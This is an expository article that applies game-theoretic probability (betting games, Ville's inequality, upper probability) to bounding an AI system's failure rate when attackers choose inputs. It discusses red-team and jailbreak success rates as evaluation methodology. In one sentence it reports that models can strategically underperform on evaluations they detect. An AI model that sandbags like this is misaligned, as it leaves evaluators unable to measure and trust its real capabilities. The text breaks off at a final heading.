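# Bounding an AI system's failure rate with game-theoretic probability

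## The betting game and why it needs no random process

Game-theoretic probability builds probability theory out of betting. It begins with one player who announces odds and another who bets against them, whereas the standard theory begins with a probability distribution over everything that might happen. A statement about probability then becomes a statement about how much money the bettor can make. The statistician Glenn Shafer and the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk set out the theory in *Probability and Finance: It's Only a Game!* (2001) and *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Probability and Finance* (2019). Their research page, The Game-Theoretic Probability and Finance Project, has more than 50 working papers.

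The theory makes no assumption about where outcomes come from, so they may come from a coin, a market, or an opponent who has seen the bets. This matters for AI systems because some users try to make them fail. Anyone who states or judges an upper limit on such a system's failure rate has to do so without knowing what those users will try next.

### The ordinary bound

A run is one use of the system, scored 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not. A tester makes 3,000 runs and sees no failures. The usual calculation assumes that every run has the same chance of failing, independently of the others. If that chance were 0.1%, the probability of seeing no failures would be 0.999^3000, or about 0.05, and a higher failure rate would make it even lower. The tester therefore reports, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1%, because a system at or above that rate would pass this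 test at most one time in twenty.

If a system completes n runs without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n) at confidence c. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, reports that 29, 299 and 2,995 clean runs put the rate below 10%, 1% and 0.1% respectively at 95% confidence. Drug safety uses the same arithmetic, called the "rule of 3". If a side effect never appeared among n patients, the upper 95% limit on its risk is about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule as a regulatory requirement.

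The figure 0.999^3000 is a product of 3,000 factors, and multiplying them assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the tester wrote only 30 prompts and made 100 rewordings of each, and all the rewordings of a prompt succeed or fail together. Then the 3,000 runs amount to 30 trials, which support a bound of about 9.5%, about 95 times as high as the one reported.

A second assumption of *R-BED* is that trials come from the operating distribution, meaning the mix of inputs the system will meet in use. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 of ordinary traffic triggers a failure. A random sample of 3,000 prompts will contain no failures about 74% of the time. But an attacker who finds one of the bad prompts can send it a thousand times in a row, and the same system will fail on close to 100% of those runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a harm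 rate is not a property of the model alone, because it also depends on the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol.

Attackers also learn from each refusal what to try next, so the probability that run 500 fails depends on the 499 runs before it, and there may be no single rate for the tester to estimate. The model can also create dependence between runs. Kaur notes that models can strategically underperform on evaluations they detect, and if one such policy governs every answer in a test, the answers are no longer separate pieces of evidence.

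It is hard to see what would justify any particular probability distribution over attackers and their methods, even if assuming one might rescue the calculation. Frongillo (2025) observes in *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* that this difficulty is widespread, because people apply probability to data for which it would often be preposterous to suppose that an underlying random process exists.

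### The game, move by move

The game has three players. Forecaster, who announces the odds, is whoever claims a failure rate, usually the developer. Skeptic bets against those odds. Reality, which decides the outcomes, is the model, its users and anything else that determines whether a run fails.

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer give the protocol for outcomes of 0 and 1 in *Defensive Forecasting*. Skeptic starts with capital K_0 = 1, and each run n goes as follows.

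1. Forecaster announces a price p_n between 0 and 1. This is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the run fails and nothing if it succeeds.
2. Skeptic announces a number of tickets s_n. A positive number is a bet on failure. A negative number means that Skeptic sells tickets and so bets on success. Zero means that Skeptic sits the run out, and fractions are fine.
3. Reality announces the outcome y_n, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.
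4. Skeptic's capital becomes K_n = K_(n−1) + s_n(y_n − p_n).

The one restriction on Skeptic is that the capital may never fall below zero, whatever the other players do. Skeptic bets before the outcome is known, so this limits the size of the bet. Skeptic can buy at most K_(n−1)/p_n tickets, or sell at most K_(n−1)/(1 − p_n). The sequence K_0, K_1, K_2 and so on is called the capital process.

Every player sees every move. Reality moves last in each round, so Reality knows both the price and the bet before choosing the outcome. In the full protocol, Reality also begins each round by announcing some background information, which could be the prompt, and Forecaster and Skeptic may use it however they like. Shafer (2023) points out in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* that one person could play both Forecaster and Skeptic, or both Forecaster and Reality. An AI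 developer is close to playing the second pair, because it both announces the failure rate and builds the system.

In the three rounds below, the developer starts with a claim of 10% per run. This is much higher than anyone would accept in practice, but it keeps the numbers readable.

| Round | Price p_n | Most tickets Skeptic could buy | Tickets bought s_n | Outcome y_n | Capital K_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
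| 1 | 0.10 | 10 | 2 | 0 (success) | 1.00 − 0.20 = 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 8 | 2 | 1 (failure) | 0.80 + 1.80 = 2.60 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 10.4 | 4 | 0 (success) | 2.60 − 1.00 = 1.60 |

In round 3 the developer raised the price after seeing a failure, which the rules permit. Forecaster only has to give Skeptic a price for the next run, and need not say what that price would have been had round 2 gone the other way. *The diachronic Bayesian* (Vovk, 2023) gives the example of a weather service. The game records only whether each day was wet or dry, but the service also receives data from stations around the world, and no realistic protocol could list it all. Similarly, a developer who hears of a new attack overnight can change the price in the morning.

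Reality could also have chosen the outcome in response to Skeptic's bet. In round 2 Skeptic held two tickets on failure, so a successful run would have cut Skeptic's capital to 0.60. But somebody who fears failures would want that outcome, since Reality can take money from a buyer of failure tickets only if the system doesn't fail.

### Upper probability

We can define probability using this game. An event's upper probability is the least starting capital with which Skeptic can guarantee having at least 1 if the event happens, without ever going below zero.

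If a ticket that pays 1 when a run fails costs 0.10, Skeptic needs at least 0.19 to guarantee a capital of 1 if at least one of two runs fails. Skeptic first buys 0.9 tickets on the first run for 0.09, leaving 0.10. If the run fails, the tickets pay 0.90, which brings the capital to 1, and Skeptic stops. If it succeeds, Skeptic spends the remaining 0.10 on one ticket for the second run, which pays 1 if that run fails. The standard probability calculation for two independent runs also gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, but the betting strategy requires only that tickets be on sale at 0.10 when each run begins, not that the runs be independent.

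*The generality of the zero-one laws* (Takemura, Vovk and Shafer, 2008) defines upper and lower probability formally. A strategy is prudent if its capital can never become negative. The upper probability of an event E is the infimum of the numbers ε for which a prudent strategy starting with capital ε reaches at least 1 on every sequence of outcomes in E. The lower probability of E is 1 minus the upper probability that E does not happen. If the prices determine an ordinary probability for E, the upper and lower probabilities both equal it. Otherwise, the upper probability is greater than the lower.

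Claims about failure rates usually leave such a gap. A developer who says "at most 10%" offers to sell failure tickets at 0.10 but not to buy them. Skeptic can bet on failure, and the upper probability of failure on the next run is 0.10. Skeptic cannot bet on success, so Skeptic must start with 1 to be sure of having 1 after a success. The upper probability of success is therefore 1, and the lower probability of failure is 0. This fits the claim, which allows for a system that never fails.

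This kind of reasoning is as old as probability theory. In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat corresponded about how to divide the prize of a contest that ends early. Frongillo compares their methods using a best-of-three match for $100, in which one player has already lost the first game. Pascal worked backwards. Winning the next game would level the match and make that player's position worth $50, while losing would make it worth nothing, so it is worth $25 now. Fermat counted the four possible outcomes of two more games, found that the player wins the prize in one of them, and also arrived at $25. Pascal's method also gives a betting strategy, which is to stake $25 on the next game and, after a win, the resulting $50 on the one after. The two methods agree because, under fairly general conditions, for games of finite length, the game-theoretic price equals the highest expected value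 under any distribution consistent with the odds.

The same method applies to the clean record of 3,000 runs. Let Forecaster price failure at 0.001 on every run, and let Skeptic bet everything on success each time. A clean run multiplies the capital by 1/0.999, and a single failure wipes it out. After 3,000 clean runs a starting capital of 1 has become about 20.1, so the upper probability of a clean record is 0.999^3000, or about 0.05, the figure in the ordinary bound. The inputs could have come from anyone, in any order. Skeptic has shown that 0.001 was too high a price for those 3,000 runs. The bet provides no evidence about runs that nobody has yet priced or made, so a tester who wants to apply the result to next month's users still needs some reason to think that their runs will resemble those in the test.

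### Ville's inequality

The French mathematician Jean Ville introduced the capital process into probability theory in his 1939 thesis. His central result is a limit on how often a bettor can get rich against correct odds.

**Ville's inequality.** If the odds are right, the chance that Skeptic's capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

With α = 0.05, the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty, no matter how long the game lasts or how Skeptic bets.

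The conditional failure probability r_n is the probability that run n fails given everything that happened before it. Skeptic's expected gain on run n is s_n(r_n − p_n), which is zero when the odds are right, meaning p_n = r_n. If Skeptic only buys tickets, the expected gain is zero or less as long as r_n is no higher than p_n. So Skeptic's expected capital never exceeds 1, even if Skeptic stops on first reaching 20. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can be 20 or more at most one time in twenty. *Using game-theoretic probability for probability judgment* (Shafer, 2008) uses this result to sum up the theory as the principle that you don't get rich if the probabilities are right.

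The argument does not assume independence or a constant rate. The probabilities r_n may change sharply as attackers learn, as long as the prices track them.

Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) report in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* that Ville called the result the theorem of gamblers' ruin, after the gambler who keeps playing in the hope of winning the casino's entire capital. They add that the inequality is slightly loose when bets come in discrete rounds, because the capital usually jumps past the threshold rather than landing on it. The true chance of a false alarm is then a little below α.

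The inequality above refers to probabilities r_n, and a reader may doubt that an adversary's choices have probabilities. The betting game gives a version that doesn't use them. For any strategy that starts with capital 1, scaling every bet down to a twentieth gives a strategy that starts with 0.05 and reaches 1 whenever the original reaches 20. By definition, the event "capital reaches 20" therefore has upper probability at most 0.05. This follows from arithmetic on the bets alone, so it holds for every sequence of outcomes.

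Ville also proved a converse. If an event has probability less than ε under some distribution, there is a strategy for betting against that distribution whose capital exceeds 1/ε whenever the event happens. Vovk and colleagues call this the universality of testing by betting, meaning that any conventional test that rejects a claim when some rare event occurs can be replaced by a bet. Ville was criticizing Richard von Mises's view that a sequence is random if no gambler can profit by choosing when to bet. *Game-Theoretic Probability and Defensive Forecasting* (Shafer, 2007) explains that Ville found this condition too weak, because a gambler who also varies the size and direction of the bets can get rich on sequences that meet it.

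### From winnings to evidence

So far this is mathematics, and mathematics alone cannot discredit a developer's claim. That takes a principle connecting the game to the world.

The traditional link between probability and the physical world is Cournot's principle, that an event of small probability, named in advance, will not happen. If it does happen, the probability was wrong. Jacob Bernoulli had an early version of the idea in 1713, when he treated very high probability as moral certainty. Antoine Augustin Cournot argued in 1843 that probability theory connects to the physical world only by ruling out such events. A heavy cone could in principle balance on its tip, but nobody expects to see it. Maurice Fréchet gave the principle its name in 1949.

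Shafer proposes a different one, the fundamental principle for testing by betting. Suppose a bettor starts with one unit of capital, bets against a forecaster and never risks more than that unit. The larger the ratio of final to initial capital, the more the bettor discredits the forecaster. In the three rounds above, the ratio was 1.60, which is next to no evidence against the developer. Shafer and Vovk had earlier called the idea "the fundamental interpretative hypothesis of probability" in their 2001 book and "the game-theoretic version of Cournot's principle" in their 2019 book.

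Applying Cournot's principle to an event of probability α is equivalent to betting the whole unit on it, ending with 1/α if the event happens and 0 if it does not. This differs from spreading the capital over many small bets when a test runs longer than planned. Suppose a developer claims a failure rate of 0.1% per run, and a tester announces that four or more failures in the first 1,000 runs will count as a refutation. At the claimed rate, this has a probability of about 0.019. The tester sees three failures. Under Cournot's principle, the claim is not refuted, and the tester cannot validly run another 1,000 and pool the results, because nobody specified that larger event beforehand. A bettor who made many small bets would still have money, quite possibly more than at the start, and could keep betting.

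Shafer calls this freedom optional continuation, which means deciding whether to collect more data, and what kind, after looking at the data so far. It is broader than optional stopping, where the experimenter fixes the full plan at the outset and may only cut it short. People do this whether or not their statistical methods remain valid when they do. Ramdas and colleagues cite an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to deciding whether to gather more data after checking the results for significance. Red-teamers do something similar, and desirable, when they drop a dull line of attack to pursue a promising one.

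Despite this freedom, Skeptic may not add capital after losses. A tester who places several separate bets against the same claim must report them together, as total final capital divided by total initial capital. If ten testers start with 1 each, and one reaches 20 while nine lose everything, the score against the developer is 20/10 = 2. Reporting only the successful tester would give a misleading score of 20.

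The score is also the final capital, not the peak. Skeptic had 2.60 after round 2 of the example but bet again and lost, so the score is 1.60. Ville's inequality gives the peak a weaker meaning. A statistician may treat 1 divided by the highest capital so far, here 1/2.60 or about 0.38, as a p-value, the conventional measure of how surprising a result would be if the claim were true. Shafer warns against reading more into the inequality than this. He writes that a theorem authorises nothing, and that the rule for peaks does not permit changing the experiment or the betting strategy halfway through. If a tester resolves to stop on reaching 20 and does so, the peak and the final capital are the same.

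### A law of large numbers for every sequence

If the bettor does not get rich, a law of large numbers lets us draw a conclusion about the failure rate. We give the full proof, which is short and follows Vovk and colleagues.

Choose a number ε, positive and no larger than 1/2. On every run, let Skeptic buy s_n = εK_(n−1) tickets, a fixed fraction of the current capital. The cost is at most εK_(n−1), so bankruptcy is impossible. Each run multiplies the capital by 1 + ε(y_n − p_n), and after n runs

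K_n = (1 + ε(y_1 − p_1)) × (1 + ε(y_2 − p_2)) × … × (1 + ε(y_n − p_n)).

Now suppose that Skeptic has not grown rich, in the sense that K_n is no more than some constant C. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(1 + ε(y_1 − p_1)) + … + ln(1 + ε(y_n − p_n)) ≤ ln C.

For any t between −1/2 and 1/2, ln(1 + t) is at least t − t². Apply this to each term with t = ε(y_i − p_i). The squares (y_i − p_i)² are never more than 1, so together they subtract at most ε²n, and

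ε × [sum of (y_i − p_i)] − ε²n ≤ ln C.

Divide by εn and rearrange:

average of y_i − average of p_i ≤ (ln C)/(εn) + ε.

The average of the y_i is the observed failure rate, and the average of the p_i is the average price. So either the failure rate exceeds the average price by no more than the quantity on the right, or Skeptic's capital has passed C. With C = 20, n = 10,000 and ε = 0.0173, that quantity is about 3.5 percentage points. With a million runs and ε = 0.00173, it is about 0.35 of a percentage point. For a claimed failure rate of 0.1%, even the smaller margin is too wide to be of much use. Most of the slack comes from counting every squared difference as 1, when nearly all of them are close to zero if failures are rare. Better-chosen bets remove much of this slack.

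Shafer and Vovk (2001) show in *The Bounded Strong Law of Large Numbers* that the small quantity ε disappears in the long run. Skeptic splits the starting capital among infinitely many accounts with ever smaller values of ε, so that any lasting excess of failures over prices makes at least one account grow without limit. Skeptic only needs to buy tickets for this, which suits an "at most" claim. Showing that failures do not fall short of the prices requires the right to sell tickets.

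Shafer's 2007 paper gives a practical form of the result. Take a long series of events, each with an upper probability of at most 0.1 once the one before it is settled. We can then be all but sure that only about a tenth of them, or fewer, will happen. The events need not be independent in any sense.

The theorem holds whoever or whatever sets the prices. Shafer and Vovk mention physical theories, stock markets and the Iowa Electronic Markets, where traders bet on elections. But the theorem's value depends heavily on how the prices are set, because it compares failures with prices and does not show whether the prices were low enough to be acceptable. For example, a developer who priced every run at 1 could never lose to this strategy, because failures cannot outnumber runs. This is the crudest case of defensive forecasting, which means choosing prices so that a known betting strategy cannot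 gain.

The theorem does not restrict Reality. It guarantees that either the bound on failures holds or Skeptic gets rich, even if Reality sees each bet before choosing the outcome. Shafer and Vovk stress that no diabolical behaviour by Reality can break this guarantee, but Reality is free to let Skeptic get rich. Suppose the price is 0.001, Skeptic plays ε = 1/2, and an attacker has found a prompt that works every time. Skeptic's capital grows by a factor of almost 1.5 with each failure, so it passes 20 times its starting value only after eight failures. The expectation that Skeptic will not get rich lies outside the mathematics, as Shafer and Vovk say of their hypothesis. It expresses trust in Forecaster, and an attacker does not have to behave as it predicts.

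## Stating a failure claim that a bet can test

A developer claims that a system fails at most 1% of the time. Testing this claim by betting requires a price for a ticket that pays 1 if the next run fails. The obvious price is the claimed maximum rate, p0 = 0.01. Because the claim only sets an upper bound, Skeptic may buy tickets but not sell them. If Skeptic buys s_t ≥ 0 tickets before run t, the run changes Skeptic's capital by s_t(y_t − p0), where y_t is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise.

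Skeptic is not allowed to sell because the claim sets only an upper limit on the failure rate. If Skeptic could also sell at 0.01 and staked everything on success in every run, 299 runs without a failure would leave Skeptic with more than 20 times the starting capital. A perfect record would then count as strong evidence against the developer's claim.

That bet on success tests the opposite claim, that the system fails at least 1% of the time, and winning it supports the developer. A critic who wants to show that the developer is wrong buys tickets on failure. If Skeptic bets against "at most 1%" and doesn't win, the result supports neither side, since Skeptic may have bet badly. So a developer who wants to show that a system is safe needs someone to win the bet on success.

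Erreygers (2026), in *Allowing for Imprecision in the Game-theoretic Characterisation of the Poisson Process*, works out one-sided prices for events that occur at random times. Forecaster states a lower and an upper bound on the rate, and Skeptic may bet that events will come faster than the upper bound or slower than the lower one. The gap between the bounds acts like a currency dealer's spread between buying and selling prices. The claim "at most 1%" corresponds to bounds of 0 and 0.01. Skeptic may then sell tickets as well, but only at a price of zero, which can never make money. Erreygers also shows that widening the bounds never lowers the capital Skeptic needs to guarantee a given payoff, so a vaguer claim is never easier to refute.

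### What counts as a failure, and as a run

Someone has to decide whether each ticket pays. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) study attack success rates, which measure how often attempts to make an AI system misbehave succeed. Like Kaur, they argue that such a rate means little until the testers have specified what counts as success and who is attacking. They also distinguish the criteria for success from the judge who applies them, which may be a person, a program that searches for certain words, or another AI model. People care about whether the criteria are met, but each ticket pays according to the judge's verdict.

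A poor judge can mislead in either direction. Suppose a system really fails on 0.2% of runs, but the judge also flags 1% of the good answers. The judge will report failures on about 1.2% of runs, and Skeptic will slowly get rich against a developer whose claim of 1% was true. If the judge instead misses half of all failures and raises no false alarms, a system with a true rate of 2% will look as though it just meets the cap. A refutation therefore shows that the judge's failures are too frequent, and someone has to check separately that these are the failures that matter. (Failures that nobody records pay nothing at all, and need other methods.)

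A criterion for misbehaviour must be relevant to safety as well as precise. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a tester could define misbehaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus", which is clear but has nothing to do with safety. They also note that most studies of jailbreaking (using crafted prompts to get around a model's refusals) equate safety with refusing harmful requests, an assumption that researchers increasingly question.

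What counts as a run matters just as much. Some studies count one answer to one prompt, while others sample many answers and count a failure if any of them is harmful. If each answer fails independently with probability 1%, a session of 50 answers contains at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39.5%. To keep the rate per session at 1%, the developer would need a rate per answer of about 0.02%.

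Two systems with the same average failure rate per answer can give different results when users try again. The table compares two systems that both fail on 1% of answers to randomly chosen prompts.

| | Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 1% of prompts always fail, the rest never |
|---|---|---|
| One try at a random prompt | 1% | 1% |
| At least one failure in 50 tries at the same random prompt | 39.5% | 1% |
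| One try at the worst prompt | 1% | 100% |

Changing a setting can move a real system between these extremes. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled answers to 100 harmful prompts at different settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but success probabilities varied much more between prompts as the temperature rose. A claim about failures should therefore name the settings as well as the model, because a bet won at one temperature gives little evidence about how the model behaves at another.

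An agent that works continuously may have no natural division into runs. In the game that Erreygers describes, Skeptic can instead pay per unit of time. If a developer claims at most 0.02 failures per hour, a ticket costs 0.02 for each hour Skeptic holds it and pays 1 for each failure during that time. Skeptic can decide when to open and close the bet based on what has happened so far.

### Who is in the claim, and what Skeptic can see

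A developer may want to leave hostile users out of the claim. Someone must then decide, before seeing the outcome, which users are hostile. Otherwise the developer can answer every failure by calling the user an attacker, and no record will ever refute the claim. Skeptic does not bet on the excluded runs, so any winnings are evidence about ordinary users only. If the claim covers hostile users too, Skeptic may win because the attackers have improved rather than because the system has got worse. Those winnings still count against the claim, because the developer promised a rate that would hold against attackers.

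The price also depends on what Skeptic knows when betting. In the previous section's example, one prompt in 10,000 of ordinary traffic triggers a failure. Suppose the developer claims a failure rate of at most 0.1%. A Skeptic who bets before seeing the prompt pays 0.001 for a ticket worth 0.0001, and will lose money. A Skeptic who sees each prompt first, and recognises one that will trigger a failure, can stake everything on it and multiply the capital by 1,000.

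These two Skeptics are testing different claims, because "the probability that run t fails, given everything that happened before it" depends on what "everything" includes. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) distinguishes the information available to observers from a fuller set that also includes Reality's chosen probability for the next outcome. If the history included every random number that the model was about to use, r_t would always be 0 or 1, and a cap between them could hold only if the system never failed. Ramdas and colleagues describe games in which an intermediary discards some of the information before Skeptic sees it. Shafer points out that, in general, a test shows whether forecasts are good relative to the tester's knowledge and skill. A developer should therefore state whether bettors will see the prompt, the user's history and the results of earlier attacks.

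### Every run or the average

"At most 1%" may mean that r_t never exceeds 0.01, or only that the average of the r_t so far never does. The difference matters when the risk is concentrated in a few runs. Suppose a fault makes a system fail on every hundredth run and on no other. The average never exceeds 1%, but r_t is 1 on run 100. A Skeptic who has noticed the pattern can wait for that run, spend the whole capital on 100 tickets, and finish with 100. This correctly refutes the per-run cap but is no evidence against the average cap, which is true.

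*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* deals with the same problem in comparing two forecasters, such as weather services. The strong hypothesis is that the first service is no better than the second on any day, so rejecting it shows only that the first had an edge on some day. The weak hypothesis is that the first service is no better on average, and rejecting it shows that the first was ahead on average at some point. The paper's tests are for the weak hypothesis and let Reality choose the probabilities in any way, even after seeing the forecasts.

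For failure rates, Skeptic can test the average cap by staking the same fraction of capital on every run. Let Skeptic always buy aK_(t−1) tickets, where a is a fixed number below 1/p0. Run t then multiplies the capital by

1 + a(y_t − p0), whose expected value given the past is 1 + a(r_t − p0).

Since 1 + x is never more than e^x, the product of these expected factors over n runs is at most

e^(a × [sum of (r_t − p0)]),

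which is 1 or less whenever the average of the r_t is at most p0. Now divide each actual factor by its expected value. The results multiply up to a process that is fair whatever the r_t are, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the average cap holds throughout, Skeptic's capital is never larger than this process, and so it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 as well.

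With a = 2, such a Skeptic has 0.98^99 × 2.98, or about 0.40, after 100 runs of the faulty system. The betting strategy behind the law of large numbers in the previous section also stakes a fixed fraction, so it tests the average as well. A Skeptic who raises the stake on suspicious runs can make far more money, but the winnings are then evidence only against the per-run cap.

The claim also has to specify when the average must be under the cap. The calculation above requires it at every point. If the developer promises only that the average over a year will be at most 1%, the system may do very badly in January without breaking the promise, and Skeptic has to wait until December to claim a refutation. That may be enough for an insurer who pays for the total number of failures. A user has more reason to want the per-run cap, because a system can average 1% and still fail on every request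 in a language that makes up 1% of the traffic.

### The processes that a cap allows

In ordinary probability, the per-run claim is that r_t is at most p0 after every history. The runs need not be independent, and the failure rate need not be constant. For example, a system whose failure probability rises from zero to 1% as attackers learn satisfies a 1% cap. So does a system that fails with probability 1% on each run until its first failure and never fails again.

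But the cap excludes some kinds of dependence. Suppose 1% of prompts always fail, and a user picks one at random and sends 100 rewordings of it, which all succeed or fail together. The first has a 1% chance of failing. If it does, the remaining 99 are certain to fail, so r_t jumps to 1. Skeptic only has to wait for one failure and then buy tickets. A developer who wants a per-run cap to hold with such users must either prevent repeated attempts or count the whole batch as one run.

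Frongillo calls a process sequentially consistent with the odds if no available bet has a positive expected gain after any history, apart from histories with probability zero. Here the expected gain on s tickets is s(r_t − p0), and Skeptic can choose any s ≥ 0. The consistent processes are therefore exactly those in which r_t stays at or below p0, apart from histories with probability zero.

This suggests two ways to measure how surprising a record of failures would be. One is its upper probability, the least starting capital that guarantees Skeptic at least 1 if the record occurs. The other is its highest probability under any consistent process. Frongillo relates them through a contest in which Reality gains 1 if the record occurs and loses whatever Skeptic wins. If Skeptic must choose a betting strategy first, the lowest limit Skeptic can guarantee on Reality's net gain is the upper probability.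 If Reality must first choose a probability distribution, it should choose a consistent one, since Skeptic could otherwise profit without limit by scaling up a favourable bet. Reality's best expected gain is then the highest probability under any consistent process. Going second is never a disadvantage, so the first measure is at least as high as the second. A minimax theorem proves that they are equal.

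The proof for a cap on failures over a fixed number of runs works backwards from the last run, a method Pascal used. Suppose Skeptic will need capital A after the next run if that run fails, and capital B if it succeeds.

- If A is larger than B, Skeptic should buy A − B tickets. The capital needed now is p0 × A + (1 − p0) × B, which is the expected requirement when the run fails with probability p0.
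- If A is no larger than B, tickets are of no help, and Skeptic needs B, the expected requirement when the run cannot fail.

In both cases, the capital needed now is the largest expected requirement over all r_t between 0 and p0. Repeating this step backward to the first run shows that the starting capital equals the highest probability that any consistent process can give the event.

The process that makes an event most likely need not have a constant failure rate. With a cap of 10%, two independent runs at 10% have a probability of 0.18 of producing exactly one failure. If the rate instead drops to zero after a failure on the first run, and otherwise stays at 10%, the probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which is the upper probability. For events of the form "at least this many failures", the constant rate p0 gives the highest probability. So the figure of 0.019 for four or more failures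 in 1,000 runs at 0.1%, calculated by treating the runs as independent, is also correct when attackers choose every input, provided that the per-run cap holds.

### How general the agreement is

The general result for a finite number of runs is Theorem 4.15 of Frongillo's December 2025 paper. It allows almost any kind of outcome, such as the severity of a harm, rather than just 0 or 1, and it also works backwards one round at a time. On each round, the available bets must be combinations of finitely many basic ones, each with a limited possible loss. Every outcome must also have a positive probability under at least one consistent distribution. The tickets above meet these conditions as long as p0 is above 0. The paper's first page has a notice that it is work in progress and that "mistakes are likely, and substantial revisions may follow". The argument above is enough to establish the binary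 case without this theorem.

Known results about probability can be converted into results about betting in this way. Frongillo does this for a standard limit on how far a sum of bounded outcomes can stray, in a game where the bettor can only buy. For a 1% cap and 10,000 runs, the result gives 345 or more failures an upper probability of at most 0.05. This limit is very loose, since the exact upper probability already falls to 0.05 at about 117 failures. The theorem also proves only that a suitable betting strategy exists and doesn't construct it, although Shafer and Vovk had already found one for this example.

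The agreement can fail if the conditions do not hold. Suppose a ticket pays the severity of a harm, which can be any number from 0 to 1, and the developer claims that the expected severity is zero, so tickets are free. Every consistent process then gives probability 0 to any harm. But Skeptic cannot turn a small stake into 1 whenever harm occurs, because the harm may be so slight that even a million tickets pay almost nothing. The upper probability of any harm occurring is therefore 1. Frongillo uses an example of this form to show why every outcome needs a positive probability under some consistent process.

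In a game without end, a bettor with unlimited credit can bet 1 on heads at every toss of a fair coin until ahead by 1, which happens with probability one even though each bet is fair. The rule that Skeptic's capital may never fall below zero prevents this. For games without end, Frongillo credits Shafer and Vovk with a minimax theorem that requires a finite set of outcomes on each round and a continuity condition on the bets. The theorem covers rounds that end in failure or success, but a counterexample shows that it does not extend to rounds whose outcome can be, for example, any number from 0 to 1.

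### A failure rate under attack

All of this assumes that r_t can stay below the cap. If an attacker can force a failure on a run, r_t is 1 for that run, and any cap below 1 is false. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* allows Reality to choose a distribution that puts all its weight on one outcome. One might conclude that an AI system under attack has no failure rate, only a list of which prompts cause failures.

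This is right for some systems. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and the attacker has found a prompt that makes it fail, that prompt will work every time. The observed failure rate then measures how often the attacker chooses to use it. If such a system failed on 0.3% of last month's runs, that figure reflects how people used it last month and doesn't limit next month's failure rate.

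However, many attacks depend on luck. At temperatures above zero, a model may refuse a prompt nine times and comply the tenth, and the attacker cannot control which attempt succeeds. The claim can then be that, for every prompt and every earlier conversation, the model's own sampling produces a failure with probability at most p0. This fits the order of play in the game, where the attacker announces a prompt, Skeptic sees it and bets, and only then does the model draw its random numbers. Since p0 bounds the probability of failure in that last step, nobody has to assign probabilities to what attackers will do. This seems to be the clearest way to define a failure rate under attack.

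The claim is also demanding, since one prompt that causes a failure half the time refutes any cap below 50%. Even a true cap of 1% per answer gives little protection against an attacker who can make 500 attempts.

A run's outcome can also be uncertain because the attacker doesn't yet know which prompts work. The chance that the next attempt will succeed may be tiny until someone finds a working prompt, and 1 afterwards, so a per-run cap may be true for 499 runs and false on the 500th. The developer would then do better to redefine a run. If a run is a week of attacks by a given team, and a failure means that the team finds at least one new working prompt, then the outcome is uncertain each week and a cap can be meaningful. The developer would also have to promise to fix each prompt once it is found, because the cap covers discoveries and not what attackers do with them. Setting the cap would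 require judging how good next week's attackers will be, which the version based on the model's sampling avoids.

### Whether the game adds anything

Ordinary probability theory can test the same claim without a game. It treats "r_t is at most p0 after every history" as a composite null hypothesis, meaning one that contains many probability distributions. In the version that Ramdas and colleagues give, Skeptic chooses a payoff that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the hypothesis. For a 1% cap, any such payoff amounts to some cash and some tickets at 0.01, perhaps with a little money thrown away, so the bets and the capital are the same as in the game.

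Vovk (2009), in *Prequential probability*, proved a much broader agreement for outcomes of 0 and 1 when Forecaster may change the price on every run and Skeptic may both buy and sell. For all events of practical interest, the upper probability from betting equals the highest probability the event has under any strategy Forecaster might have used to set the prices.

Ordinary probability can test some hypotheses more fully than the simple game can, including the average cap on failures. This cap allows run 100 to fail for certain after 99 runs on which failure was impossible, so no bet that could profit from a failure on run 100 has an acceptable expected value under every distribution in the hypothesis. Ramdas and colleagues explain that for some very broad hypotheses, the simple game leaves Skeptic no way to make money. One remedy is to play many games at once, each against part of the hypothesis,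 and count only the worst result. This gives an e-process, a measure of evidence whose expected value under the hypothesis is at most 1 no matter when one stops. The capital from staking a fixed fraction on every run is an e-process for the average cap. *A composite generalization of Ville's martingale theorem using e-processes* (2022) extends Ville's link between improbable events and successful bets to such hypotheses, although it needs a stronger condition on the event than zero probability under every distribution.

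Shafer argues for the game because forecasts often don't come from a probability model. They may come from a neural network or a physical model of the atmosphere, and the bettor can still test them one by one. To set up the same test in ordinary probability, the statistician has to assume that the forecasts belong to some distribution over all possible histories. Vovk calls the assumption that Forecaster follows any strategy non-trivial.

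Frongillo's theorems show how closely the two theories agree, but Frongillo still sees advantages in the game-theoretic one. For example, it gives a strategy for betting against an improbable event, and two events that both have probability zero may need quite different bets. But Frongillo rejects one common argument for it, that ordinary probability forces people to specify a probability for everything. Many standard theorems hold for a whole set of distributions but leave the set unstated.

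For a fixed cap, Shafer's argument has little force. A developer who claims at most 1% on every run has already said what the price would be after any history, so nobody has to invent the rest of the pricing strategy. The two approaches give the same bets, the same capital and the same threshold, and a tester can use whichever is easier to explain. They still differ in what a refutation commits people to. In ordinary probability, large winnings are evidence against every process that keeps r_t below the cap, which assumes that the runs have such probabilities. In the game, large winnings show only that the developer priced the tickets too low. The game's advantage is greater when the developer sets a new price for each run, as a model that forecasts its own failures would, because then nobody knows what the prices would have been on histories that did not occur.

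## Sizing the bets and reading the capital

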